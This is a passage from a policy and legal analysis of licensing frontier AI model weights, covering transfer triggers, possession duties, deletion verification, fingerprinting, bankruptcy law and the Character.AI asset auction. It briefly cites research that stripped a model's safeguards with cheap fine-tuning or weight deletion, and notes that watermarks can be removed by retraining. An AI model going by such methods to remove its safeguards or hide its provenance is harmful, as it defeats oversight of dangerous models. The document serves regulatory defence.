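A licensing law could require consent after any of three changes:

- **Control of the licensee:** someone gains control, in law or in fact, of the company that holds the licence, directly or through a parent.
- **Direction of the model:** someone gains the power to decide who may use the model, for what purposes and with which safeguards.
- **A full copy:** a company that did not have a complete copy of the weights receives one.

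The table shows whether each trigger would have applied if the developer had held a frontier licence. It leaves out Nvidia's deal with Groq, which involved no frontier developer, and adds three other arrangements for comparison.

| Deal | Control of the licensee | Direction of the model | A full copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company B buys Company A's parent | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it until B makes a copy |
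| Company B buys only the weights of M | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| SpaceX–xAI | Catches it, but a full review would be needless | Misses it if the test looks through SpaceX to Musk | Misses it unless SpaceX receives a copy |
| Microsoft–Inflection | Misses it | Catches it only if Microsoft received the weights | Catches it only if Microsoft received the weights |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it once Microsoft has a copy |
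| Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX | Rightly ignores it | Rightly ignores it | Probably catches it, needlessly if the regulator has approved the data centre |
| OpenAI's 2024 fundraising | Rightly ignores it | Rightly ignores it | Rightly ignores it |

A trigger based on control is familiar to lawyers and works well for share sales. It doesn't cover Microsoft's position at OpenAI, because Microsoft has its own rights to the models and doesn't need control of OpenAI to use them. It also wouldn't cover a sale of the weights alone.

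A trigger based on who directs the model comes closest to what a regulator cares about, since whoever sets the safeguards can remove them. It is also the hardest trigger to apply. OpenAI's safety committee can halt releases, so a literal rule would have required consent to give it that power. The same rule might cover the American administration's role in approving customers for GPT-5.6. A regulator could exclude bodies that can only veto decisions, but it would still face long arguments about contracts like those between Microsoft and OpenAI, which have many confidential terms.

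The copy trigger covers anyone who could run the model without the developer's help, which is a question of fact. Its weakness is that computing suppliers hold copies too. Axios reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. If Anthropic trains or runs its models on those machines, the parent of a rival lab must have their weights on its computers in some form. That is worth a regulator's attention, but treating every new data centre contract as a sale would slow developers down for little benefit. *Certified Safe* proposed approving data centres separately. A developer could then move weights to an approved host by notifying the regulator, provided the host had no right to use them itself.

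The copy trigger and the control trigger work best together. The regulator would have to consent before anyone gained control of the licensee, and before any company received weights that it could use for its own purposes. Reorganisations under the same ultimate owner, such as SpaceX–xAI, would need only a notice and, where necessary, a guarantee from the new parent. The regulator could also keep a reserve power to treat a change in who directs the model as a transfer. It would use this power for unusual contracts, such as one that leaves the weights with Company A but lets Company B decide which safeguards apply.

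This combination would still miss Microsoft–Inflection if no weights moved. To cover such deals, a regulator could use the licence to name the security and monitoring posts that the developer must keep filled, and require prompt notice if a large share of those staff leave. Microsoft told the CMA that hiring from a rival is an important part of a free labour market. A regulator shouldn't be able to stop engineers from changing jobs, but it could require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model until it had replaced the staff who left.

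## How could licence conditions be made to follow the weights?

Licence conditions would follow the weights most reliably if it were unlawful to possess a frontier model's weights without a licence, because the duties would then bind whoever has the file. A rule requiring consent to a sale would also have force, as it does with reactors, because a buyer who ignored it couldn't lawfully keep the weights. Contract terms between seller and buyer help, but are weak on their own. No legal design fully deals with retained copies, because nobody has found a way for a seller to prove that it kept none.

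### Four legal designs

Under a fresh-licence rule, Company A's licence for model M lapses when it sells the weights, and Company B must apply for its own. Britain treats nuclear sites this way. The regulator can write conditions to suit Company B, and if Company B later sells to Company C, Company C must apply too. As in Britain, the old licence should end only when the new one takes effect, and the law should forbid the handover until then.

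Under a consent rule, the existing licence passes to Company B once the regulator approves, as in American nuclear and radio law. The conditions continue without a break, but the regulator wrote them for Company A. For example, Condition 1 might name Company A's data centres and would need amending before it could apply to Company B. Each later sale needs a new consent.

Neither rule does much about a buyer who never seeks approval. Suppose Company B sells M to Company C in secret. The regulator can fine Company B and revoke its licence, but Company C has no licence to revoke. If the law requires a licence only for training and public deployment, Company C can keep the weights and run them privately.

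A possession duty closes that gap by requiring anyone with a usable copy of the weights to register it, guard it to a set standard and admit inspectors. American law places similar duties on laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. The duty applies to Company C as soon as it receives the file. It also applies to a lender who seizes the weights or a thief who steals them, though a thief is unlikely to register.

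A possession duty is hard to draft. It must cover altered versions of the weights, because a little further training changes the numbers in the file, and it could borrow the wording of the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders to do this. It would also have to exempt weights that anyone can download, or thousands of hobbyists would be breaking the law. Cloud companies that store weights for a customer could have a lighter duty that covers security but not monitoring.

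In the United States, a possession duty might also face a free-speech challenge, because courts have treated some computer code as protected expression. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that weights are instructions to a machine and do not communicate ideas between people. That makes them more like compiled software than like the source code that programmers write and read, and a federal appeals court declined to protect compiled software in a 1999 case. A duty to guard a file also restricts expression less than a ban on publishing it, so condition 1 looks safer in court than condition 2.

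Under the contract design, the law obliges the seller, Company A, to write the five conditions into the sale contract and to make Company B impose them on any later buyer. This is cheap and quick because no official has to approve anything. But Company B makes its promises to Company A, which has already been paid and may see no reason to spend money on a lawsuit. A legislature could let the regulator enforce Company B's promises directly, but this wouldn't help against a Company C that never promised anything.

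| Design | Who is bound after the first sale | Who can enforce | If B sells to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh licence | B, under its own licence | The regulator | C must apply; if it doesn't, the regulator can punish B but perhaps not C |
| Consent | B, under A's old conditions and any new ones | The regulator | B and C need consent again; the same gap if they don't ask |
| Possession duty | B, and A if it keeps a copy | The regulator | C is bound on receipt, and B too if it keeps a copy |
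| Contract terms | B, by its promise to A | A, and the regulator if the law says so | C is bound only if B makes it promise |

A rule requiring a fresh licence or the regulator's consent works best when combined with a possession duty. The possession duty applies even to holders who avoid the regulator, and the approval process lets the regulator examine a buyer before it receives the weights. The choice between a fresh licence and consent matters less, because the regulator can change the conditions under either.

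### What happened to contract terms on open models

Developers of openly shared models have for years used licence terms to try to control what strangers do with their weights. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) studies responsible AI licences, most of which forbid uses such as discrimination and disinformation. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the number of repositories using the main family of these licences grew from 209 in September 2022 to 41,700 in January 2024. McDuff and colleagues argue that such terms can govern use until legislation catches up, and that developers can fit them to the weaknesses of a particular model. For example, a translation model with a high error rate may be fine for recreation but dangerous for medical documents. If Company A sold M, it would similarly know things about the model that no statute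 could anticipate.

Licence terms have not been passed on reliably. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 supply chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. They linked datasets to models using information that developers post on Hugging Face, and found the applications by searching code on GitHub for programs that call those models. They recorded the licence labelled at each stage and sorted the licences into seven categories by the obligations they impose. One category covers terms written specifically for AI, such as responsible AI licences and Meta's Llama licences.

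In the 87,639 chains with a recognisable label at every stage, these AI-specific terms survived 4.2 per cent of the steps from model to application. In 77.9 per cent of those steps, the application instead carried a permissive label, which allows almost any use. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has AI-specific terms, but 314 of the 321 labelled applications built on it had dropped them. Permissive labels survived from dataset to application 95.1 per cent of the time. Labels that impose duties are therefore much more likely to be lost than permissive ones.

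The 4.2 per cent figure probably overstates how often a duty legally ends. Jewitt and colleagues tracked labels, not legal status, and a programmer can put a permissive label on their own code while the model it calls stays under its original terms. This is still a problem in practice, because the next person sees only the permissive label. The study also covers only openly shared models, mostly popular ones, whose developers named their training data. Developers do this for only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face.

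A private sale of M would start from a much stronger position than an open release, because many people who download an open model never clearly agree to anything. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that the documentation for only 106 of them referred to a use policy. They add that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms behind a link that the user may not have noticed. Company B could not claim to have missed the terms, because its lawyers would have negotiated the contract. The 4.2 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to the first sale of a frontier model, but it is more relevant to the third or fourth, when nobody who agreed the original terms is still involved.

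Enforcement has also been rare. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Henderson and Lemley wrote that they knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms, even where misuse was plain. Meta used copyright law in 2023 to request the removal of unofficial copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest its requests.

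### Why doubtful copyright matters

A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies a work without permission, including people it has never dealt with. If Company A owned copyright in M's weights and allowed Company B to copy them only on certain conditions, it could sue Company C for making an unauthorised copy. A contract with Company B gives Company A no such claim, because Company C didn't sign the contract.

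Henderson and Lemley think weights probably have no copyright in the United States. American copyright law requires a human author. Engineers choose the training data and the method, but an automatic process sets the billions of individual numbers. Copyright also excludes purely functional things, such as methods of operation. The best counter-argument is that courts protect compiled software, which is also a string of numbers that people can't read. Henderson and Lemley reply that compiled software comes from code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes weights.

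There is no settled precedent on the point. The Supreme Court declined to reconsider the human-author requirement in a case about artwork that an AI generated autonomously, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026). The requirement stands, but the case was about a model's output, not its weights.

The doubt also affects the contract between Company A and Company B. Some American courts refuse to enforce a promise not to copy something that copyright law does not protect, and condition 2, the ban on publication, is close to such a promise. A confidentiality clause in a negotiated sale would probably be easier to enforce than terms on a website, since companies routinely protect trade secrets that way. Trade secret law can also apply to a third party who knew that the weights came from a breach of confidence, but it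 stops helping once the weights are public.

Company A might have a claim against Company C in Europe that it lacks in the United States. The EU has a right that protects investment in a database even where copyright doesn't apply, and *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) suggests that this right could arguably cover weights.

Even if copyright clearly covered the weights, it would do little to enforce the licence conditions after an outright sale, because it would pass to Company B along with the weights. Company A could keep the copyright and give Company B only permission to use the model, but public safety would then depend on Company A's willingness to sue Company B.

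Other people's copyright could also complicate the handover. If M can reproduce long passages of the books it was trained on, the weights may legally count as containing copies of those books. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that copying the weights onto a company's server could then be a new infringement unless fair use excuses it. Company B would probably want Company A to cover that risk. The risk of infringement gives authors a reason to object to the sale, but it doesn't help the regulator.

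### What Company B must show

Company B gets M's abilities with the file, along with the refusals Company A trained into it, but almost nothing that the five licence conditions require. Security depends on buildings, access controls and staff, and monitoring depends on software and people that Company A may keep for its other models.

A model's refusals are not a substitute for licence conditions, because anyone with the weights can remove them. Henderson and Lemley cite research that stripped the safeguards from a version of ChatGPT with less than a dollar's worth of fine-tuning, and other work that removed a model's safeguards by deleting 3 per cent of its weights.

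| Condition | What it depends on | What Company B should show before the handover |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security | Data centres, access controls and guards | Every site that will hold M has passed an inspection |
| 2. No publication | Who can copy the file out | No single employee can export the weights |
| 3. Monitoring | Logs, misuse detectors and reviewers | A system that already works on M, with staff to run it |
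| 4. Incident reports | Monitoring, and people who recognise an incident | Named staff, and Company A's record of past incidents |
| 5. Withdrawal | Control of every running copy | A rehearsal in which Company B shuts M down everywhere |

The security inspection has to cover more than Company B's headquarters. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that companies run finished models on rented chips and in shared data centres in many places, and that the same weights stay in use for millions of requests. A thief therefore has many places to try and plenty of time. Company B should have to list every site and every host, and tell the regulator before adding one. The security standard should be at least as strict as the one in Company A's licence, and stricter if Company B is a more attractive target, for example because it will hold several frontier models in one place.

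The size of the file helps the defender somewhat. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the leading openly available models at about one terabyte. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could move that much data in a little over two hours. If Company B capped outgoing traffic from the machines that hold M at 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take more than nine days, and someone might notice. Compression would shorten both times, and a cap would not stop an employee from walking out with a drive. Still, a cap is cheap, and an inspector can check it.

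A buyer from outside the industry would struggle most with monitoring. Company A may have built its misuse detectors from months of M's traffic, and its reviewers will know which warnings are usually false. Company B could buy the detectors along with the weights, hire some of the reviewers, or pay Company A to monitor M for the first few months. The regulator should accept any of these arrangements, so long as it works before Company B's first customer starts using M.

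The regulator does not need to repeat the tests of M's dangerous capabilities if Company B will run the same weights with the same safeguards. It can check that the weights are the same by comparing a short code computed from Company B's file with the code it recorded when it licensed M.

The regulator would also apply the test for transferring a nuclear licence, which requires a qualified holder and a lawful transfer. The table mostly sets out what "qualified" should mean for weights. A company that could show everything in the table would be a better holder than some current developers, so it would be odd to refuse it just because it had never trained a model.

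### What a seller can certify about its own copies

Because Company B can withdraw only the copies it controls, the regulator also needs an account from Company A of what it has kept.

Company A can certify every place where it stored the weights, including backups and the intermediate versions saved during training, and when and how it deleted each copy. It can get written confirmation from its cloud hosts and partners. A senior officer can sign the certificate and face a personal penalty for knowingly signing a false one. In a large company, another copy is quite likely to turn up later, so Company A can also promise to report any that does.

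It can't prove that the list is complete. Barnett writes that the "verifiable deletion of AI model weights is an unsolved problem." Ordinary training spreads many copies of a model across different chips and saves many more along the way. Even a tamper-proof log of the training run might not account for every copy, because someone with access to the hardware can sometimes extract weights from the physical signals it gives off. The developer is better placed than any outsider to do this.

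Proving that a company still has a file is much easier. Suppose that when the regulator granted the licence, it recorded a short code for each small piece of M's weights. It can now ask Company A for 500 pieces chosen at random and check each against its code. If Company A had lost even 1 per cent of the pieces, the chance of at least one wrong answer would be 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 per cent. A pass shows that Company A can still access essentially the whole file.

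The same method can't prove that Company A has deleted M, because the company could keep a copy and pretend it can't produce the pieces. Proof of deletion would have to cover every storage device that Company A or its partners have ever used, including any they haven't disclosed.

*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes protocols for proving that a single device has erased its memory. In the simplest one, the checker sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory, which leaves no room for whatever was there before. The checker then asks for random blocks of that data and times the replies, so that the device can't fetch the answers from an accomplice further away. Bursuc and colleagues designed this for small, cheap devices, not data centres. Even if someone scaled it up, it would prove only that Company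 A had overwritten a particular machine, and any copy already made elsewhere would remain.

Developers who try to delete training data face the same limit. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a system that removes chosen records from the store it uses to rebuild a model, but cautions that this doesn't show the records have been erased from backups, caches, checkpoints or other copies.

A law that made every sale wait for proof of deletion would therefore stop all sales, or else lead officials to accept paperwork as proof. A better law would treat an undeclared copy as an offence under the possession duty, protect employees who report one, and let a seller keep a declared copy if it also keeps a licence. Company A may have a good reason to keep a copy, such as existing customers who rely on M. Two licensed holders would be worse than one, but much better than one licensed holder and an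 undeclared copy, because the regulator could order both holders to withdraw the model.

### Registers, fingerprints and audits

A register of licensed weights could record who holds each model, at which sites and with which hosts. It would give inspectors somewhere to start and make it harder for a holder to claim it had forgotten a copy. But unless somebody checked the entries, the register would contain only what holders declare.

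The short code that identifies an exact file is little use against a dishonest holder, because changing a single weight produces a completely different code. Researchers have therefore developed fingerprints, which measure how similar two models are. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) describes a fingerprint that works directly on the weights, even when the models differ in size and design. The measured distance is zero for identical models and about 1.57 for unrelated ones. In one comparison, fine-tuned versions were typically about 0.14 from their base model.

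Ritch tested the method on 83 pairs in which one model was known to descend from the other. The method identified 82 of them, with the threshold set so that it wrongly matched 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. Comparing a thousand models of 8 billion weights each costs about $30 in computing, not counting the time to download them. A regulator could afford to run it routinely, though at that threshold a search through a thousand unrelated models would produce about ten false matches for someone to investigate.

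Ritch also checked 101 models on Hugging Face whose uploaders had named a parent model. Two appeared unrelated to the named parent, and several others were closer to a different model. These may be innocent mistakes, but a register that relied on holders to describe their own models would presumably contain similar ones.

Fingerprints have serious limits as evidence. Ritch's method can't show which of two related models came first. It also can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another's answers, because the new model's weights look unrelated. Ritch did not test the method against anyone trying to hide a model's ancestry, and most of the test models were small by frontier standards. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), found that existing methods often fail after routine changes such as fine-tuning and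 compression, or when someone tries to remove the evidence. It describes fingerprint matches as generally probabilistic rather than conclusive.

A more basic problem is that the regulator can run Ritch's test only on weights it already has. The regulator could use the test to show that a model seized from Company C came from M, but not to find an undisclosed copy.

Watermarks can help when the regulator can only send questions to a suspect model. A developer trains the model to give a particular odd reply to a secret prompt, then checks whether the suspect gives the same reply. If the regulator required a different secret mark in each holder's copy, it might be able to tell from a leaked copy who had leaked it. But Company B could try to remove the mark with further training, which Liu and colleagues count among the main threats to this kind of watermark.

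Chips could eventually record which models they run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that occasionally save a signed code for the part of a model in their memory, and estimates that this is one to five years away. An inspector could then check whether Company A's chips had kept running M after the sale. The records would not cover a copy in storage or one running on chips without the feature.

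Audits are more useful than any of these tools alone, because an auditor can look for contradictions between them. If Company A certified that it had deleted M in June, its access logs should show that nobody opened the file in July, and its backup system should not be restoring a terabyte that isn't on the list. An auditor can also interview the engineers. A thorough audit makes it risky to hide a copy, especially for a company with many employees, but it can't rule out a copy on a single hidden drive.

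### When a light review would do

All these checks take time. If M is worth $1 billion and loses half its value each year, as in the earlier example, a 30-day review would cost at most about $55 million in lost value. Suppose the review makes Company B improve its security enough to cut the chance of theft in the first year from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. The review is worth the wait if a theft would do more than about $2.75 billion of damage. For a 10-day review, the break-even point falls to a little under $1 billion.

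These figures are invented, and no one knows how much damage the theft of a frontier model would do. If M could help someone carry out a major cyberattack or build a biological weapon, the damage could easily exceed either amount. But if M is a year old and equally capable weights are free to download, a theft adds little harm and even ten days may be too long. A regulator should therefore base the depth of its review on what the model can do now, not on how it compared with its rivals when it was licensed.

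Licence conditions should take account of what the deal changes. If a reorganisation under the same ultimate owner needs only a notice, the new parent should still have to confirm that it won't move or copy the weights without telling the regulator.

A buyer that already holds a licence for a model of similar capability should also get a faster route. The regulator has inspected the buyer's data centres and knows its staff, so it only needs to check that the buyer has room for M under the same protections, that the monitoring works on M, and that Company A has accounted for its copies. These checks might take only days. The regulator could offer the same route to cloud companies and investment funds by letting them apply for approval as holders before they have a particular model in mind.

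A fast route for existing licence holders favours large companies, which could end up with most of the frontier models. Advance approval for newcomers would reduce that advantage, but only a rich newcomer could risk building a secure data centre before it had a model to put in it. A smaller buyer could rent space in a data centre that the regulator has already approved, and would then have to prove only that it could manage the people and the monitoring.

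Full review should remain the rule when weights go to a company that has never held a frontier model, or to a site that nobody has inspected. It should also apply when most of the people who monitored the model will not move to the buyer with it, even if the buyer has an excellent data centre.

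## Which obligations survive when the developer goes bankrupt?

In the United States, a bankrupt developer would have to keep meeting its licence's safety conditions for as long as it held the model, although it might never pay its fines or licence fees in full. The conditions are most at risk when the developer sells the model. A bankruptcy court can free the buyer from claims over what the seller did, and the buyer then has continuing duties only if the law imposes them on it directly or it has agreed to them. Canada's Supreme Court has put environmental clean-up duties ahead of repaying lenders, while English law has let liquidators give up environmental licences.

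No court has applied these rules to an AI model's licence, so we can only infer from other industries how they would apply to Company A and model M.

### Company A in an American bankruptcy

Suppose Company A can't pay its debts and files under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company reorganise or sell itself under a court's supervision. Its managers usually stay and take on a trustee's duties. Under section 541, nearly everything Company A owns becomes part of an "estate" used to pay its creditors.

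The estate gets only the rights that Company A already had, because filing for bankruptcy does not enlarge a company's property rights (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, 2026). If Company A needed the regulator's consent to sell M the day before it filed, it should need consent the day after. The licence normally enters the estate too, but the regulator keeps its powers over it.

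What Company A owns in the weights is less clear. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) notes that the Bankruptcy Code counts something as intellectual property only if other law protects it. For weights, that is probably trade secret law. A leak would therefore greatly reduce the sale price, so the creditors have their own reason to pay for guards.

Filing also triggers an automatic stay, which stops creditors from suing Company A or seizing its property, so a lender with a claim on the weights can't simply take them. But section 362(b)(4) exempts governments enforcing their "police and regulatory power", so the AI regulator could still order Company A to repair its security or withdraw M. The regulator could also have a court set a fine, but it would have to collect through the bankruptcy like other creditors. In a liquidation, a purely punitive fine ranks behind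 ordinary debts, so the threat of one no longer deters much.

While Company A stays in business, a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 959(b), requires whoever runs it to obey the laws of the state where its property is. A federal licensing law would apply by its own terms. All five conditions of M's licence therefore continue. The cost of meeting them generally counts as an expense of running the estate, which is paid before ordinary debts but after a lender with a claim on the company's assets. A court can charge that lender for the reasonable cost of preserving its collateral, such as the cost of guarding the weights.

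Company A will probably sell M under section 363, which allows a sale "free and clear" of claims. The creditors' claims move from the weights to the money from the sale. The law firm Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* explains that this protection covers the bankrupt company's past acts, but not necessarily the buyer's later use of a model. Company B therefore doesn't inherit a fine for Company A's failure to report an incident in May, but if it leaves M unguarded in December, it is liable if a law requires it to guard M.

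A possession duty would survive the sale, because Company B would owe it as the new holder rather than inheriting it from Company A. Most duties in current AI statutes would stay with Company A, which trained M. Government lawyers often ask for a clause in the sale order that preserves any regulatory duties the buyer will have as the new owner. This clause is useful, but it can't create a duty that the statute omits.

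Section 365 lets a bankrupt company such as Company A assign many of its contracts to a buyer, even if they forbid assignment. The main exception is for contracts that other law treats as personal to the original parties, and courts have held that these include non-exclusive licences of intellectual property. If Company A built part of M with technology licensed from another developer, that developer may be able to block the assignment. In the federal circuit that includes Delaware, Company A may not even be able to keep such a licence without the developer's consent, as Morgan Lewis explains. Courts there ask whether the law would forbid an assignment, even if Company A doesn't plan one.

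A private licensor could therefore veto part of the sale, but section 365 doesn't give the regulator a similar veto, because a government licence isn't normally a contract. The licensing statute has to provide one, as the American nuclear and radio statutes do by requiring the regulator's consent for involuntary transfers.

| Step | Unpaid fee or fine from before the filing | Duty to guard M |
|---|---|---|
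| Filing | Becomes a claim against the estate | Continues |
| Automatic stay | The regulator can't collect directly | The regulator can still enforce it |
| Running the business | Waits for the creditors' payout | Company A must comply, usually at the estate's expense |
| Sale free and clear | Stays with the estate | Binds Company B only through a law or a promise |
| Payout to creditors | The estate pays part of it or nothing | Continues while Company A holds a copy |

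### When a duty becomes a debt

The left-hand column of that table is based partly on *FCC v. NextWave* (2003). NextWave bid about $4.7 billion for 63 mobile phone licences in 1996 and agreed to pay in instalments. It filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC said the licences had been cancelled automatically when NextWave missed a payment, and auctioned the frequencies again for almost $16 billion.

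The Supreme Court ruled against the FCC by eight votes to one. Section 525 of the Bankruptcy Code forbids a government to revoke a licence solely because a bankrupt company hasn't paid a debt that bankruptcy could cancel. The FCC argued that its motive was regulatory, since prompt payment helped to show who would use the frequencies best. The Court held that the motive was irrelevant, because "a debt is a debt", even when paying it is also a condition of the licence.

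An AI regulator therefore could not revoke Company A's licence just because the company had missed its annual fee. Section 525 also bars revocation solely because a company has filed for bankruptcy, so a clause ending the licence upon filing would probably fail. The regulator could still revoke the licence if Company A had dismissed its guards, even if it did so for lack of money. Congress could exempt AI licences from section 525, as it has done for licences under some agricultural laws.

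A safety duty can also turn into a debt if the government takes over the work. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), a court had appointed a receiver to clean up a hazardous waste site after its operator failed to do so. The state then sought money from the operator for the cleanup. The Supreme Court held that bankruptcy could cancel his obligation to pay, but that anyone in possession of the site still had to obey environmental law. A regulator that moved M to a government server and billed Company A might likewise become one of its creditors, so it would do better to order Company A to protect M.

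*Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986) limits a bankruptcy trustee's power to abandon property. Quanta Resources had stored waste oil in leaking containers at a site in New York, and more than 70,000 gallons of it were contaminated with toxic chemicals. The trustee abandoned the site because it was worth less than its mortgages and the cost of cleaning it. The Bankruptcy Code allows trustees to abandon burdensome property. He dismissed the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system, and New York spent about $2.5 million to make the site safe.

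The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a trustee can't abandon property if doing so would break a law reasonably designed to protect the public from "identified hazards". A footnote limits the ruling to imminent and identifiable harm and excludes speculative future violations.

Company A's lawyers would rely on that footnote, arguing that weights on a disconnected drive aren't leaking and that any catastrophe would require someone to take and misuse them. The regulator's best reply would be its own test results. The hazard would be much easier to identify if the licence recorded that M could help an amateur make a biological weapon and that thieves had already tried to steal M. Recording only that M was trained with more than 10^26 operations would help far less.

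### Canada puts the clean-up first

Canada's Supreme Court went further in *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton* (2019), usually called *Redwater* after the oil company involved. Redwater had 127 licensed wells, pipelines and facilities in Alberta and owed its main lender about C$5 million. The receiver, Grant Thornton, wanted to sell the productive wells and leave the spent ones to the regulator. Closing the spent wells would have cost more than the productive ones were worth.

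Canadian law treats an environmental order as an ordinary claim if the company owes the obligation to a creditor and incurred it before the bankruptcy, and if a court can put a monetary value on it. Five of the seven judges held that Alberta's regulator was not a creditor, because it was enforcing a public duty and would not benefit financially. They also thought it too uncertain whether the regulator would do the work itself and claim the cost. The estate therefore had to spend the sale money on the wells before paying the lender.

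The two dissenting judges argued that this gave the regulator a priority that Parliament had not granted. Lenders can also complain that they pay for damage they didn't cause, but Redwater's lender lent against wells that could operate only under a licence, and it could have allowed for the cost of closing them.

The ruling would cost an AI lender much less than an oil lender. Suppose that M sells for $300 million, the lender is owed $400 million, and guarding M until the sale and deleting the leftover copies costs $20 million. If those duties are paid for before the lender is repaid, the lender receives $280 million instead of $300 million. Oil wells can cost more to close than they ever earn, but a model needs no physical cleanup. The ruling would cause the lender a serious loss only if the duty is to delete M and the regulator allows no sale.

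### English liquidators can give up a licence

In England, a liquidator may disclaim "onerous property", which includes property that is hard to sell or that brings a continuing liability. In *Re Mineral Resources* (1998), a judge held that this power didn't cover waste management licences, because environmental law set out its own ways to end them. The Court of Appeal overruled that decision the following year in *Re Celtic Extraction*. It held that such a licence was property the liquidators could disclaim, even though the polluter would then escape its duties under the licence.

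The court in *Celtic Extraction* called the licence property partly because its holder could transfer it and it had a market value. A non-transferable licence, such as a British nuclear site licence, might therefore be harder to disclaim, though the court did not decide that.

Scottish judges reached a different result in 2013, when the liquidators of the Scottish Coal Company wanted to abandon opencast mines and the environmental licences attached to them. A judge first allowed it, but the Inner House of the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court below the UK Supreme Court, held that the liquidators had to follow the surrender procedure in the licensing rules, which lets the regulator insist on restoration first.

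The English rule would be dangerous for M if the five conditions existed only in the licence, because the liquidator could disclaim the licence, end the conditions and still have the weights to sell. If the law banned possessing the weights without a licence, disclaiming it would immediately put the liquidator in breach of that ban.

### Notices and funds in the nuclear industry

Under 10 CFR 50.54(cc), a nuclear reactor licensee must notify the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in writing immediately after a bankruptcy filing by or against the licensee, a company that controls it or an affiliate. The notice must name the court and the filing date. The NRC can then follow the case and object to a plan that would leave the plant short of money, rather than relying on the court to find the money.

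Under 10 CFR 50.75, a licensee must also show that it can pay for decommissioning. It can pay the money into a separate fund in advance, build up the fund over the plant's life, or provide a guarantee or insurance. The minimum for the largest pressurised-water reactors is $105 million in 1986 prices. The NRC's formula for updating that figure weights labour costs at 65 per cent, waste burial at 22 per cent and energy at 13 per cent. Licensees report on their funds at least every two years. The money is held in a trust outside their control, which makes it hard for creditors to reach.

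An accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia shows what these rules are meant to prevent. Around the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy clinic moved out of its building and left behind a treatment machine containing caesium-137. The clinic wasn't bankrupt, but it broke the terms of its licence by not telling the licensing authority what it had done. In September 1987, two men removed the machine's radioactive source to sell as scrap and broke it open. A scrapyard owner bought it and shared the glowing blue powder with family and friends. Nobody recognised the danger for about two weeks. Four people died, 249 were contaminated, and officials checked more than 112,000.

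The licence still existed, but nobody was guarding the machine. Company A could likewise leave M licensed but unguarded if its engineers resigned and it stopped answering its cloud host's emails.

The comparison fails in other ways. Caesium injures anyone who opens the container, while M is dangerous only when someone with suitable chips runs it for a harmful purpose. Inspectors with radiation detectors could find the caesium, but no instrument can detect a hidden copy of M. The amount of caesium was also fixed, and it loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, whereas people can copy weights without limit. Destroying a known copy of the weights, however, costs almost nothing, while the clean-up at Goiânia produced thousands of cubic metres of radioactive waste.

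### Character.AI goes to auction

Character.AI, which ran a service where people talked to invented characters, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Google had hired its founders in a licence-and-hire deal in 2024, and the company had faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed children towards self-harm and suicide. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced that it would sell or license substantially all its assets free and clear of claims. Character.AI had no frontier licence, but the case shows how quickly an AI company's models can go to a new owner and how little a buyer may have to promise.

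Disney opened the bidding for one part of Character.AI's assets with an offer of $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company published a standard contract on 5 November for selling everything else "as is". The contract contained none of the nine conditions that thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had set in October for anyone taking over the platform and its users' data.

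On 14 November, Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before. The assets for sale included all the AI models and weights, users' chats, the brand, nine patents and 55 contracts, according to Rijo's *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026). Anyone had four days to object to the choice.

In the contract signed on 16 November, Character.AI made promises about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators, but those promises lapsed when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Smirks and Pangs made no commitment on privacy or safety after the sale. The contract also required a court order that protected Smirks and Pangs from claims over past chats and imposed no duties that it had not accepted. If the judge added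 such duties, Smirks and Pangs could presumably refuse to complete the purchase.

Forty-two attorneys general objected to the auction, and the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL CHALLENGES PLAN TO AUCTION OFF CHARACTER.AI USERS’ PRIVATE CHATS* (2026) sets out their reasons. The buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data when users asked, and could pass the data to a new owner without telling anyone. The contract named no parent company and allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn. According to Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026), the states also argued that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards that consumer protection and chatbot laws require. That argument is the closest in the case to a claim that licence conditions should bind a model's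 new owner.

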